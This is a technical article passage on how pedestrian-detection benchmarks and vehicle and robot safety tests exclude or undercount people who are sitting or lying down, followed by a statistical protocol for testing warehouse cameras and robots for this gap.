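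A minimum height in pixels excludes people on the ground until they are very close. For the Caltech camera, Dollár and colleagues estimate the distance of a person 1.8 metres tall as 1,800 divided by their height in pixels. For a body of any height, this becomes:

distance in metres = 1,000 × height above the ground in metres / height in pixels

A standing person is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres. Someone lying across the view, 0.3 metres high, reaches 50 pixels only at 6 metres. A car travelling at 55 km/h covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so it could no longer stop in time once this person met the subset's 50-pixel minimum.

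Feifel and colleagues object to the subset for a related reason. They show a CityPersons image in which the "reasonable" rules exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle. They argue that missing this person matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd, and propose separate miss rates for different groups. One group, the foreground, consists of clearly visible people within the distance an automated vehicle needs for emergency braking. At 30 km/h, they put that distance at 22 metres. A standing adult that far away is about 190 pixels tall in these images.

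The proposal would make scores more relevant to safety, but it uses height in pixels as a stand-in for distance. Someone lying across the road at 22 metres would be only about 34 pixels high (190 × 0.3 / 1.7), so the rule would place them in the background until they were about 4 metres away.

### How ignore regions work

Dollár and colleagues introduced ignore regions in their 2009 benchmark for people who would be unfair or impossible to score. Missing someone in an ignore region does not count against the detector, and a box drawn there counts as neither a correct detection nor a false alarm.

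If an annotator deletes the label of a casualty on the pavement, the benchmark counts any detection of that person as a false alarm. If the annotator marks the casualty with an ignore region instead, the detector's score is the same whether or not it finds the casualty.

The Caltech benchmark always ignores people less than 20 pixels high, people near the edge of the image, groups too dense to label one by one, and figures that may not be people. The image holds too little information about the first two, and annotators can't label the last two reliably. Ignoring people because of their posture is different, because an annotator can often draw an accurate box around someone sitting on a kerb.

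Benchmarks also match boxes to ignore regions more loosely than to labeled people. In EuroCity Persons, a detection isn't penalized if more than half of it lies inside an ignore region. Suppose the true box for a person lying down is 160 by 50 pixels, and the detector boxes only the head and shoulders, an area of 50 by 50. The overlap score is 2,500 / 8,000, or 0.31. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the normal rules count both a miss and a false alarm. Inside an ignore region, the same box doesn't affect the score, so the benchmark doesn't record whether the detector found the person or how well it placed the box.

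### The rules in six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Posture labels | Effect on the detection or tracking score |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | A "sitting-lying" tag | Ignores everyone with the tag |
| CityPersons | "Sitting person" and "other person", for unusual postures | Ignores both groups |
| KITTI | A "person sitting" class | Probably ignores sitting people |
| Caltech | None | Counts anyone labelled as a clear individual |
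| nuScenes | Sitting or lying, standing, moving | Counts all three as pedestrians |
| CVPR 2019 tracking challenge | A category for people who are static or not upright | Neither rewards nor penalises tracking them |

In EuroCity Persons, annotators drew boxes around sitting and lying people and tagged them, so most of the work needed to score them separately is already done. But the public ranking hosted by TU Delft has no column for posture. One leading entry has a log-average miss rate of 4.2% on the "reasonable" subset, 21.6% on occluded people and 13.9% on "all". Sitting and lying people appear to be ignored in every column, including "all".

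The CityPersons dataset has about 35,000 labelled people. Roughly 5% of them (about 1,750) are sitting, and around 2% are in other unusual postures. Zhang and colleagues call the number of sitting people considerable, but they left both groups out when training their detectors. The software didn't use sitting people as examples of either a person or background. A detector trained this way learns nothing about these groups from the dataset, and the benchmark doesn't show how well it detects them.

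KITTI, an older driving benchmark, is less clear about people who are not standing. Its official page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, ranks detectors on a "moderate" group whose boxes are at least 25 pixels high and does not count false alarms in areas marked "don't care". Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image collections, lists "person sitting" as a separate class from "pedestrian". According to Braun and colleagues, KITTI gives neither credit nor penalty for confusing closely related classes, so labelling a sitting person as a pedestrian would not affect the pedestrian score. KITTI has no class for people lying down.

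The Caltech pedestrian benchmark has no posture label, so an annotator could mark someone lying on the pavement as either an ordinary person or an ambiguous figure. Among clearly visible people at least 50 pixels tall, the best detectors found about 56% of those with typical box shapes and 40% of those with unusual shapes, at one false alarm per image. Dollár and colleagues note that unusual shapes often came from a person's pose or the viewing angle.

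The Caltech scoring method later made wide boxes harder to match. To stop swinging arms and legs from affecting the results, it resizes every true and detected box to a width of 0.41 times its height, keeping the centre and height the same. This works for walking people, but a box 160 pixels wide and 50 high around a person lying down shrinks to a strip about 20 pixels wide. If the detector's box is the right size but 15 pixels too far to one side, the overlap score is 145 / 175, or 0.83, before resizing and about 0.15 after, so a good detection is counted as a miss.

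#### Counting people without showing their posture

*nuScenes* (2019), which presents driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class and records posture as a separate attribute. Missing someone who is lying down therefore counts against the detector. The benchmark leaves the wheelchair class out of the detection score, as it does other classes with few examples.

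Its matching rule also suits people on the ground better than a rule based on three-dimensional overlap. A detection counts if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Placing a box 10 centimetres too high doesn't affect the match, but the same error can bring a flat box close to failing an overlap test. If the detector finds only the legs of someone lying down and its centre is 0.6 metres off, the detection fails at the 0.5-metre limit and passes at the other three. The 4-metre limit would be far too loose for a robot that has to stop beside someone.

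The benchmark counts people who are lying down, but its average precision for pedestrians combines all postures, so that score doesn't show how often a detector misses them. The benchmark also checks whether detectors assign the right attribute, but only for people they have found. PointPillars, one of the detectors in the paper, gave every pedestrian the most common attribute in the training data, yet its attribute error for pedestrians was only 0.16, so roughly five in six labels were right.

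nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes, has enough "sitting or lying" pedestrians for a separate miss rate, so rarity is not a good reason to leave one out. *CAR* (2021), which describes another collection of labelled street scenes, reports that 16,378 of the roughly 166,000 pedestrian labels in nuImages (9.9%) are in this category. However, the category combines people on benches with people on the ground.

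The nuScenes tracking benchmark comes closer to what an alarm system needs. It measures how long a tracker takes to detect each person and the longest gap in their track. If the tracker never detects someone, their whole time in the scene counts as the delay. But it averages these times over all tracks. If 98 people in a 20-second scene each take half a second to detect and two people lying down are never detected, the average delay is only 0.89 seconds.

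The *CVPR19 Tracking and Detection Challenge* (2019) compares how well software follows moving pedestrians through crowds. Its scoring therefore neither rewards nor penalises software for detecting people who are sitting or lying, or anyone who stands still for the whole recording. Someone who squats briefly to pick something up still counts as a pedestrian. These rules are sensible for a tracking contest, but a high score is little evidence that software can find someone who has collapsed.

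### What ignoring people does to a score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 upright people and 20 who are lying down. At one confidence threshold, detector A misses 50 of the upright people and all 20 of the others:

miss rate if the 20 are ignored = 50 / 1,000 = 5.0%

miss rate if the 20 count = 70 / 1,020 = 6.9%

The table compares A with two other invented detectors.

| Detector | Upright people missed | Lying people missed | Miss rate if lying people are ignored | Miss rate if they count |
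|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| B | 55 of 1,000 | 5 of 20 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| C | 50 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 5.0% | 4.9% |

If the benchmark ignores lying people, detector A, which finds none of them, ties with detector C, which finds all of them, and beats detector B. Training a detector to find people on the ground would therefore not improve its rank, and would lower it if the detector became slightly worse at finding upright people.

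The effect on a log-average miss rate is similar. If the earlier detector, with miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, finds none of the 20 people lying down at any threshold, counting them raises its log-average miss rate from 10.0% to 12.0%.

Even when the overall miss rate includes everyone, a buyer who sees 6.9% instead of 5.0% can't tell that detector A missed all 20 people lying on the ground. Only a separate miss rate for lying people would show this.

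### The case for ignore rules

Removing ignore regions would make some benchmarks worse. To measure performance on clearly visible people, for example, researchers need to exclude hidden people without treating correct detections of them as false alarms. The same method let Pezzementi and colleagues score typical and unusual poses separately in the NREC orchard benchmark, because a detector didn't lose points for finding people outside the group under test. A EuroCity score for people who are sitting or lying would need ignore regions around everyone who is upright.

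Ignore regions also help in training. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training their detector to treat ambiguous areas and crowds as background, its log-average miss rate on Caltech fell by 1.33 percentage points. If annotators don't have time to label every sitting person accurately, marking those people as ignored is better than training the detector to treat them as background.

One practical reason to leave seated people out of a driving score is that many are probably at café tables or bus stops, where a car is unlikely to hit them. Finding more of them could improve a detector's score without making the road any safer. But the EuroCity tag groups café customers with people lying in the road, so ignoring that group also excludes the people in most danger.

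Braun and colleagues released the annotations for their training and validation images to academic and non-profit users, but withheld those for the test images. An outside team could therefore use the validation images to calculate a miss rate for people labelled as sitting or lying, without filming anything new, although only the organisers could add one to the official ranking.

### Braking tests for cars

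A product test has to set up a physical scene and repeat it. The table shows the target's posture in five test schemes. The car tests cover automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself if the driver does not react.

| Scheme | Product | Target and posture |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Cars sold in Europe | Adult and child dummies, upright |
| FMVSS 127 | New light vehicles in the United States | Adult and child dummies, standing, walking or running |
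| ISO 22733-2 | Cars | Pedestrian target, walking |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Two cylinders, one lying flat and one upright |
| South Korean certification | Video analytics | People in staged recordings, including someone collapsing |

In the international test method ISO 22733-2 (*Road vehicles*, 2023), the car drives straight while a pedestrian walks along the same road or approaches at a right angle. Neither scenario includes a person already lying in the lane. FMVSS 127, the US rule issued in 2024, includes tests in darkness and a stationary pedestrian, but the pedestrian is standing.

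Euro NCAP, the programme that gives cars their European safety ratings, adds "robustness layers" to its tests from 2026, according to Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. These layers are changes meant to make a standard scene more realistic, for example by putting street furniture or other road users around the pedestrian without completely hiding the pedestrian. The 2026 protocol limits this to one changed condition in a scenario from the 2023 tests, and the next update is due in 2029.

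The paper comes from VERDAS, a project whose partners include a Swedish test track, Volvo, Toyota and two insurers. Petersson and colleagues argue that current tests are too simple and should be more varied. Studies of real crashes have found only a limited benefit from driver-assistance systems in protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and other tests found that the systems perform worse as the surroundings, clothing, light and weather become more realistic. The team therefore looked through crash records for conditions to add.

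The researchers focused on crashes in which a pedestrian crosses the car's path in a straight line. These made up 52–69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes in the German and Swedish records, and 63–82% of deaths. Something obstructed the view in 41% of a German sample of 1,017 such crashes. The researchers also checked individual cases for posts, parked cars, bins, fences, low sun and other features that could interfere with detection.

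That list doesn't include the pedestrian's posture, and the way the team chose its cases would have made a posture problem hard to find. Someone lying in the road isn't crossing it, so the team would have excluded most such crashes at the start. In the German data, weighted to represent the whole country, "other or unknown" situations accounted for 12% of crashes but 25% of deaths. That group may include people lying on the road, but the published categories don't separate them from the many others who may be in it.

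These figures also help justify using an upright dummy. If most deaths happen when someone walks across the road, a limited number of test runs should start with that case. Japan's figures are a reason to test other cases too, because people lying on the road made up a far larger share of pedestrian deaths than of casualties. A rating based only on walking dummies gives carmakers no credit for protecting people lying on the road.

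Testing cars with a dummy lying on the road also raises practical problems. Petersson and colleagues chose changes that a test track could repeat and other tracks could reproduce. A lying dummy should be easy to position because it doesn't move, but it would also have to look like a person to the car's camera and radar from a low angle. A car that brakes for every low shape might stop suddenly for a sheet of cardboard with another car close behind. The test would therefore also need to include harmless objects, so that a car couldn't pass by braking for everything.

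An overall detection target would not protect people on the ground either. Braun and colleagues considered a detection rate of about 90% acceptable for driver-assistance systems, provided there are almost no false alarms, because a driver is still there to brake. They added that driverless vehicles need to do significantly better. A car could meet the 90% figure while missing everyone who is lying down.

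### Driverless trucks and video analytics

ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two plain cylinders to represent people. One is 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 long and lies on the floor across the truck's path. The other is 70 millimetres in diameter and 400 high and stands upright, rather like a lower leg.

The cylinders suit tests of presence sensing but are much less useful for testing a camera that recognises people. A good person detector should not classify a cylinder as a person, so a truck that relies on such a detector could fail the test even if the detector works well. A truck that stops for the cylinders may still be unable to recognise a kneeling worker.

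A truck that passes the test may still reach part of a person's body before it stops. A scanner beam 15 centimetres above the floor would hit the 20-centimetre cylinder but could pass over a fallen person's legs. The test cannot detect this problem because the cylinder is equally thick along its whole length.

In South Korea, the Korea Internet & Security Agency certifies video analytics for security cameras by testing them on recordings of particular events, such as loitering, intrusion and a person collapsing. The collapse test is closer to an emergency than any of the car tests, and buyers can see whether a product passed that category.

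A certificate for detecting a collapse does not show that the software can find someone already on the floor, or that it will work as well in a building with different cameras.

### Warnings in car manuals

Manufacturers sometimes disclose limits that a rating doesn't show. Volvo Cars tells drivers in *Collision warning*, a page from an older S60 manual, that the system "can only identify and detect a pedestrian who is standing upright". The person must also be at least 80 centimetres tall, with the whole body in view. The page does not mention crouching or lying down, but the upright requirement excludes both.

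An older Mazda CX-3 manual on the product-manual site ManualsLib warns more explicitly that the camera may not correctly detect a pedestrian who is "crouching, lying, or slouching". It also gives a height range of about 1 to 2 metres for pedestrians the camera can recognise, and a person lying in the road would be below that range.

According to Volvo's page, the function also switches off in darkness, even on lit streets. Most of the Japanese collisions with people lying on the road happened at night, so most of those people would have been outside Volvo's stated limits because of both their posture and the darkness.

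Neither manual gives a miss rate. Companies have a legal reason to warn about anything that might go wrong, so "may not detect" could describe a common failure or an occasional one. These warnings apply to older systems, and later cars may do better. A driver or fleet manager would need to check the manual for the exact model and software version, and even the absence of a warning would not prove that the car can detect someone on the ground.

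## How to test for the gap before an incident

Published scores and certificates rarely include a miss rate for people on the ground, so a site that relies on cameras or robots has to measure its own. Suppose a warehouse has eight fixed cameras and one mobile robot. The cameras should alert a supervisor within a minute if someone is on the floor, and the robot should stop before it touches anyone. The protocol below measures how often this system fails for people in each posture. It needs volunteers, floor tape, some props and a week or two of work.

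### Choosing the conditions

The safety manager and floor workers first list the places where someone could end up on the ground, such as beside the conveyor, between two racks or behind a parked pallet truck. They put places that no camera covers on a separate list, because those need another camera or a different safeguard. The team then sets up a grid of test conditions for the remaining places.

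| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing still, crouching, kneeling, lying stretched out, lying curled up |
| Share of the body hidden | None, about a third, about two-thirds |
| Lighting | Working lights, night lights |

Five postures, three levels of occlusion and two kinds of lighting give 30 combinations, or cells. The standing volunteers are the comparison group and should stand still, because in the rescue recordings detectors found walking people more easily than standing people. Distance, clothing and body direction vary within each cell, and the team records them for every trial.

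Testers should measure the light at floor level, because "night" is too vague a description. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened search images to simulate dim dusk, all three detectors failed to detect anyone. A worker whose eyes have adjusted can still find their way around in such light.

### Staging the same person in the same spot

At each marked spot, a volunteer takes up all five postures in random order, with the same clothes, lighting and obstacles. Each posture lasts two minutes, twice the time allowed for an alert. The volunteer then moves out of view until the system has reset. In some trials, a screen hides the volunteer while they get into position, because tracking software may keep tracking someone it detected walking in but fail to detect a person who was already on the floor.

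Nobody should lie in front of a moving robot, so the team can disable the robot's drive and record volunteers and a mannequin lying at several marked distances. The team can then let the robot drive towards the mannequin. If the detector scores the mannequin and the volunteers similarly in the stationary recordings, the driving results are more believable.

Matched trials can reveal a posture gap with fairly few volunteers. Suppose the team compares standing and lying in 40 independent pairs. The system finds both people in 28 pairs, neither in 2, only the standing person in 9, and only the person lying down in 1. If posture made no difference, the 10 pairs with differing results would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

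A low score is hard to explain when the test clips aren't matched. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed a motionless person from a drone. The person lay in the open in the clips from 117 metres, sat by a tree in those from 90 metres and was half under branches in those from 60 metres. In ordinary clothes, the person appeared among the 16 highest-scoring detections of YOLO11n, a small standard detector, in at most 7.5% of the sampled frames. The figure reached 92% for someone in red walking on pale gravel, filmed from 117 metres. Height, clothing, posture and cover all differed between clips, and Venkat and Anjali say they can't separate the causes.

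Clothing alone may matter a great deal. When the motionless person wore a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, though some groups had only a handful of samples. Warehouse volunteers are likely to wear high-visibility vests, so a test should include people without them, such as office staff or visiting drivers.

### Fixing the thresholds at the site

Before the test, the team records every setting that affects an alert or a stop, including the software version, the confidence threshold, the confirmation rule and the marked zones. It also records what result counts as a pass. Otherwise, someone could lower the threshold to improve a bad result, and the tested system would no longer match the one in daily use.

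A threshold that worked at one site may give far more false alarms at another. Venkat and Anjali measured this with photographs from 15 mountain locations, in two runs with the same training recipe. For each group of test locations, they set YOLO11n's threshold at a separate location, aiming for a fixed number of false detections per image, then left it unchanged.

| Intended false detections per image | Actual number, earlier run | Actual number, later run |
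|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 3.08 | 1.68 |

The detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times its target rate of false alerts. The two runs differed, so a single check at another site would not have given a reliable correction factor. A warehouse camera may do better or worse than a drone. But if a vendor promised two false alerts a day and the system produced seven, the supervisor would probably ask for a higher threshold, and the system would then miss more of the people it detects with low confidence. The posture test therefore has to come after the threshold is adjusted.

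The team can record a week of normal work and some practice trials, use them to choose the threshold, and then keep it fixed. The test should use different days, volunteers and locations. If the vendor trains the software on recordings of the practice trials, those recordings can't count as test results.

Overlap between training and test images is easy to miss, even in public data. In the version of the mountain collection that Venkat and Anjali downloaded, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. In a collection of thermal drone images, every recording block they identified appeared in both the training and the test set. Their small detector found 32.7% of people on that published split, but only 12.3% when they put each block entirely in one set or the other. They call the comparison exploratory because the two tests also differed in other ways.

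### Look-alike objects and false alarms

The test also needs scenes with nobody in them, because a system that raised an alert every minute would detect every volunteer. The team places objects that could pass for a body, such as a rolled tarpaulin, a coat, a burst sack and a long cardboard box, in the same spots and lighting, and leaves each there for as long as a volunteer would stay. The team counts false alerts from the cameras and needless stops by the robot separately, because they affect different people.

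The useful figure is the number of separate alerts a supervisor receives, which can be far lower than the number of false boxes. Venkat and Anjali's best combination of detector and checking software drew 0.64 false boxes per image. At two images a second, that is about 77 a minute, but many of them might be around the same rock.

Testers have to run the system during normal work to measure how often false alarms occur, because tests with props can't show this. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, three full days without one support a claim of "fewer than one a day" at 95% confidence. A claim of "fewer than one a week" needs three weeks without one.

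### What counts as a missed event

An event is one person in one posture at one spot, starting when a sensor could first detect them. The team must define that starting point in advance, for instance as the moment when a fifth of the body comes into view. It can then measure:

time to first detection = time of the first valid detection − time when the sensor could first detect the person

event-level miss rate = events without a valid alert or stop before the deadline / all events

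A detection is valid only if it meets the confidence threshold and the confirmation rule. The deadline for the cameras is one minute. For the robot, it is the last moment when the stopping margin is positive.

A detector can score well frame by frame and still fail under these definitions. If someone lies on the floor for 20 minutes and the camera detects them only for the last 18, the detector is right in 90% of frames, but the alert comes a minute too late.

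Delay figures can also mislead when the system never finds some people. If it finds six of ten casualties after two seconds and never finds the other four, the median delay for those it found is two seconds, which looks excellent on its own. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a paper about small neural networks on low-powered devices, reports the share of missed events alongside the median delay for detected ones. It also ignores any alarm that began before the event. A warehouse test needs the same rule. Otherwise, a camera already raising a false alarm about a crate could be credited with detecting a person who lies down beside it.

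Taiwo and Ekechi counted both single dangerous moments and dangerous events, with an event defined as an unbroken period when one pedestrian was too close to one simulated robot. The table shows how far the two counts differed for a limit of 0.5 metres.

| Scene and stopping rule | Dangerous moments missed | Dangerous events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Street, ground distance | 56.7% | 45.3% (806 of 1,778) |
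| Street, sideways distance only | 38.8% | 28.3% (503 of 1,778) |
| Hotel, ground distance | 77.5% | 71.4% (1,764 of 2,470) |
| Hotel, sideways distance only | 70.6% | 61.9% (1,530 of 2,470) |

The event figures are lower because a stop instruction at any point in the event counted as a success, even at the very end, when a moving robot might already have hit the person. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), which uses computer-generated road scenes, counts a collision as avoided only if the detector finds the person in three consecutive frames while the car still has room to brake. The warehouse test should use a similar deadline.

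### How many events the test needs

A system that finds all of the first ten people may still have a high miss rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for such cases. They were writing about small medical trials in which no patient had suffered a particular side effect, but the calculation is the same for misses:

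upper limit of the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of events)

This gives the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, when the system misses nobody. After ten events with no misses, the limit is 26%. Carter and Woolson warn against treating "none seen" as "harmless" in a small sample. The table shows how many independent events the team needs to support each claim.

| Claim about the miss rate | Events needed with no misses | Events needed if one miss is allowed |
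|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to choose a column before testing starts. If it plans 59 events, sees one miss and then continues to 93, it has given the system two chances to pass.

Good systems also often fail small tests. A system that truly misses 1% of people has only a 55% chance of completing 59 events without a miss. Allowing one miss in 93 events raises its chance of passing to 76%, and passing either test supports the same claim that the system misses under 5% of people.

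To support "under 5%" in each of the 30 cells, the team would need 30 × 59 = 1,770 events. At three minutes each, including the reset, the test would take 11 eight-hour days. A system with a true miss rate of 1% would miss about 18 people, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one cell. But if the true miss rate were 5% everywhere, one or two of the 30 cells would probably pass by chance.

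Concentrating on the most dangerous cells would be more practical. The team might run 59 events in each of the six cells that combine night lighting with someone lying down, and ten in each of the other 24. These 594 events would take about four days. Ten events are too few to show that the system works well in a cell, but they can reveal a severe problem. A system that misses half the people in a cell is very unlikely to complete ten events without a miss.

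### Why frames are not separate events

A single trial produces hundreds of frames, and it is tempting to count each as a test. But a motionless person looks almost the same in every frame, so the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, deals with the same problem in livestock, where animals from one herd tend to resemble each other. The standard correction is the design effect:

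design effect = 1 + (frames per event − 1) × correlation

effective number of observations = total frames / design effect

The correlation is 0 if the frames within an event are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. For 20 events of 30 frames each, with a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2. The 600 frames therefore give about as much information as 600 / 24.2, or about 25, independent observations.

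If the detector makes no mistakes, treating all 600 frames as independent would put the upper limit of the frame miss rate at 0.5%. With 25 observations, the limit is about 11%. For event-level misses, there are only 20 observations, so the limit is 14%. Filming each volunteer for longer would hardly change the 11% and 14% limits.

Events can be correlated too, if the same few people take part repeatedly. Suppose six volunteers do ten trials each, and results for the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 60 trials are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and detecting the person every time supports only the claim that the miss rate is under 13%. With 30 volunteers doing two trials each, the 60 trials are equivalent to 50 independent ones, and the same result supports a miss rate under 6%. Recruiting more people, and spreading them over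 more spots and days, is therefore better than repeating trials with the same few.

If the test has no misses, every result is the same, so the team can't estimate this correlation and has to assume a value, preferably based on the practice trials. If there are misses, the team can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related results. Taiwo and Ekechi resampled ten-second blocks instead of single frames, though for staged trials, resampling whole events or volunteers would be safer.

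### Actors, mannequins, rendered scenes and drills

No single kind of test subject can answer every question.

| Test subject | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers acting as casualties | Comparing postures with real bodies and clothing | They cannot safely face a moving robot |
| Mannequins | Full-speed approaches and repeated falls | They may differ from people in shape, stiffness and heat |
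| Rendered scenes | Changing one condition at a time | Miss rates may not match those at the real site |
| Emergency drills | Testing everything from the camera to the person who comes to help | They produce few events and allow little control |

Volunteers tend to lie with their arms by their sides and their faces visible, so the team can give them randomly drawn cards showing different limb positions. Volunteers also know when a trial has started and may shift to get comfortable, which makes them easier for motion-sensitive software to detect.

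The team can't use a room-temperature mannequin to test whether a thermal camera would detect a warm body. With an ordinary camera, a stiff mannequin can be easier or harder to recognise than a real person, so the team should compare the results with those for volunteers in the same clothes.

Rendered scenes are useful for finding weak points before an incident. They are less suitable for deciding whether a system passes or fails, because swapping one set of human figures for another changed recall by about 17 points in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues.

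Drills show whether the supervisor notices an alert, understands it and sends someone to the right aisle. The organisers should tell the emergency services and have someone ready to stop the drill. Two drills a year with three casualties each would take almost ten years to produce 59 events, so drills can't replace staged trials.

Even realistic exercises may not predict how a system performs in a real emergency. Venkat and Anjali describe earlier work by Manzini and Murphy, whose detector had 84% recall on images from mountain search exercises. They ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing person, Patricia Wu-Murad. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. A warehouse is much more predictable than a forest, but its team should still save the footage of every real fall or near miss and check what the system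 did.

### A checklist for reporting the results

NUP-REPORT 1.0, released as a preprint in July 2026, is a checklist for reporting tests with non-upright pedestrians. Its 30 items fall into six domains.

| Domain | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target and posture | 6 | Direction of the body, type of mannequin, look-alike objects |
| Scenario and environment | 5 | Speed, distance, light, weather, occlusion |
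| Sensors and data | 5 | Camera position, real or rendered images, separation of training and test data |
| Model | 4 | Software version, thresholds, confirmation rule |
| Performance and uncertainty | 7 | Recall for each posture, time to first detection, examples of failures |
| Vehicle-level safety | 3 | Braking assumptions, stopping margin, measured or calculated result |

The checklist's most useful requirement for a buyer may be that untested combinations are shown openly. If the warehouse team tests nobody under night lighting, those cells should appear blank, so that readers don't assume a daytime result covers them. The checklist also includes the whole delay from the sensor to the brakes, because confirmation and braking can take far longer than the 20 milliseconds per image that a vendor may advertise for its network.

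The framework has a weak foundation so far. A single author developed it from published literature, without a vote by an expert panel or a trial in several laboratories. The author is an inventor on a Japanese patent application related to fallen-person detection and might benefit if more companies adopted such technology. However, the checklist doesn't recommend a product, and most of its items are ordinary good practice.

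The checklist was written for road vehicles, so a warehouse would have to adapt it. The robot's speed can replace the vehicle's, and for fixed cameras the last domain could cover the alert deadline and how quickly staff respond. The team should also add the number of false alerts per day and needless stops per hour, because the precision measure the checklist includes doesn't show on its own whether a supervisor could tolerate the system.

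NUP-REPORT has no pass mark. A vendor could complete all 30 items for a detector that misses 60% of people lying down, but the buyer would at least know that miss rate.

### Who could set a pass mark

A pass mark should depend on how often people need the system and what else protects them. The site's owner and the workers who face the risk are best placed to estimate both. Suppose someone collapses alone in view of the warehouse cameras about once every two years, and the owner and workers accept at most one unnoticed collapse in 20 years. The whole system may then fail in at most 10% of cases. If staff respond in time to 95% of alerts, the cameras have to detect 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7% of collapses, an event-level miss rate of at most 5.3%. A test of 59 independent events without a miss would support that. If staff responded to only 60% of alerts, roughly the share that supervisors acknowledged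 at Willesden Green, even a perfect detector would not be enough.

The robot needs a stricter limit. Suppose it meets someone on the floor twice a year, and the owner and workers accept one collision in 100 years. The robot may then fail to stop in only 0.5% of encounters, and proving that directly would take 598 events without a miss. If a laser scanner already stops the robot in 95% of these encounters, the camera can miss 10% of people and still meet the target, and proving that takes only 29 events without a miss. This works only if the two sensors fail independently, which they may not, since both might miss an arm lying flat behind a pallet.

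*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses similar reasoning for an emergency braking system that has to recognise signs. It derives a limit on misses per image from the acceptable failure rate of the whole system. If a robot gets ten images before its deadline and needs detections in at least three, a detector can miss almost 39% of images and still fail to confirm only 1% of people. This assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. If all ten images look nearly the same, the same detector could miss almost 39% of people, so the pass mark should apply to whole events rather than single images.

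Few small firms could do these calculations without help. Insurers, regulators or certification bodies could publish a standard method and require vendors to report miss rates by posture. The Korea Internet & Security Agency already certifies software by testing it on staged collapses, and could add tests with people who are already lying on the floor when the recording starts. A national pass mark seems premature while nobody has comparable results from different sites. A mark that suits a supervised shop could also be far too lax for a warehouse with one worker on the night shift. For now, a buyer can write the local limit and the test method into the purchase contract and have someone other than the vendor run the trials.

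A pass applies only to the settings and software version tested. After an update, the team can replay the security camera recordings through the new version overnight. Replay is less informative for the robot, because a different decision would have changed its path and everything it recorded afterwards, so the team would need to repeat at least some of the mannequin runs.
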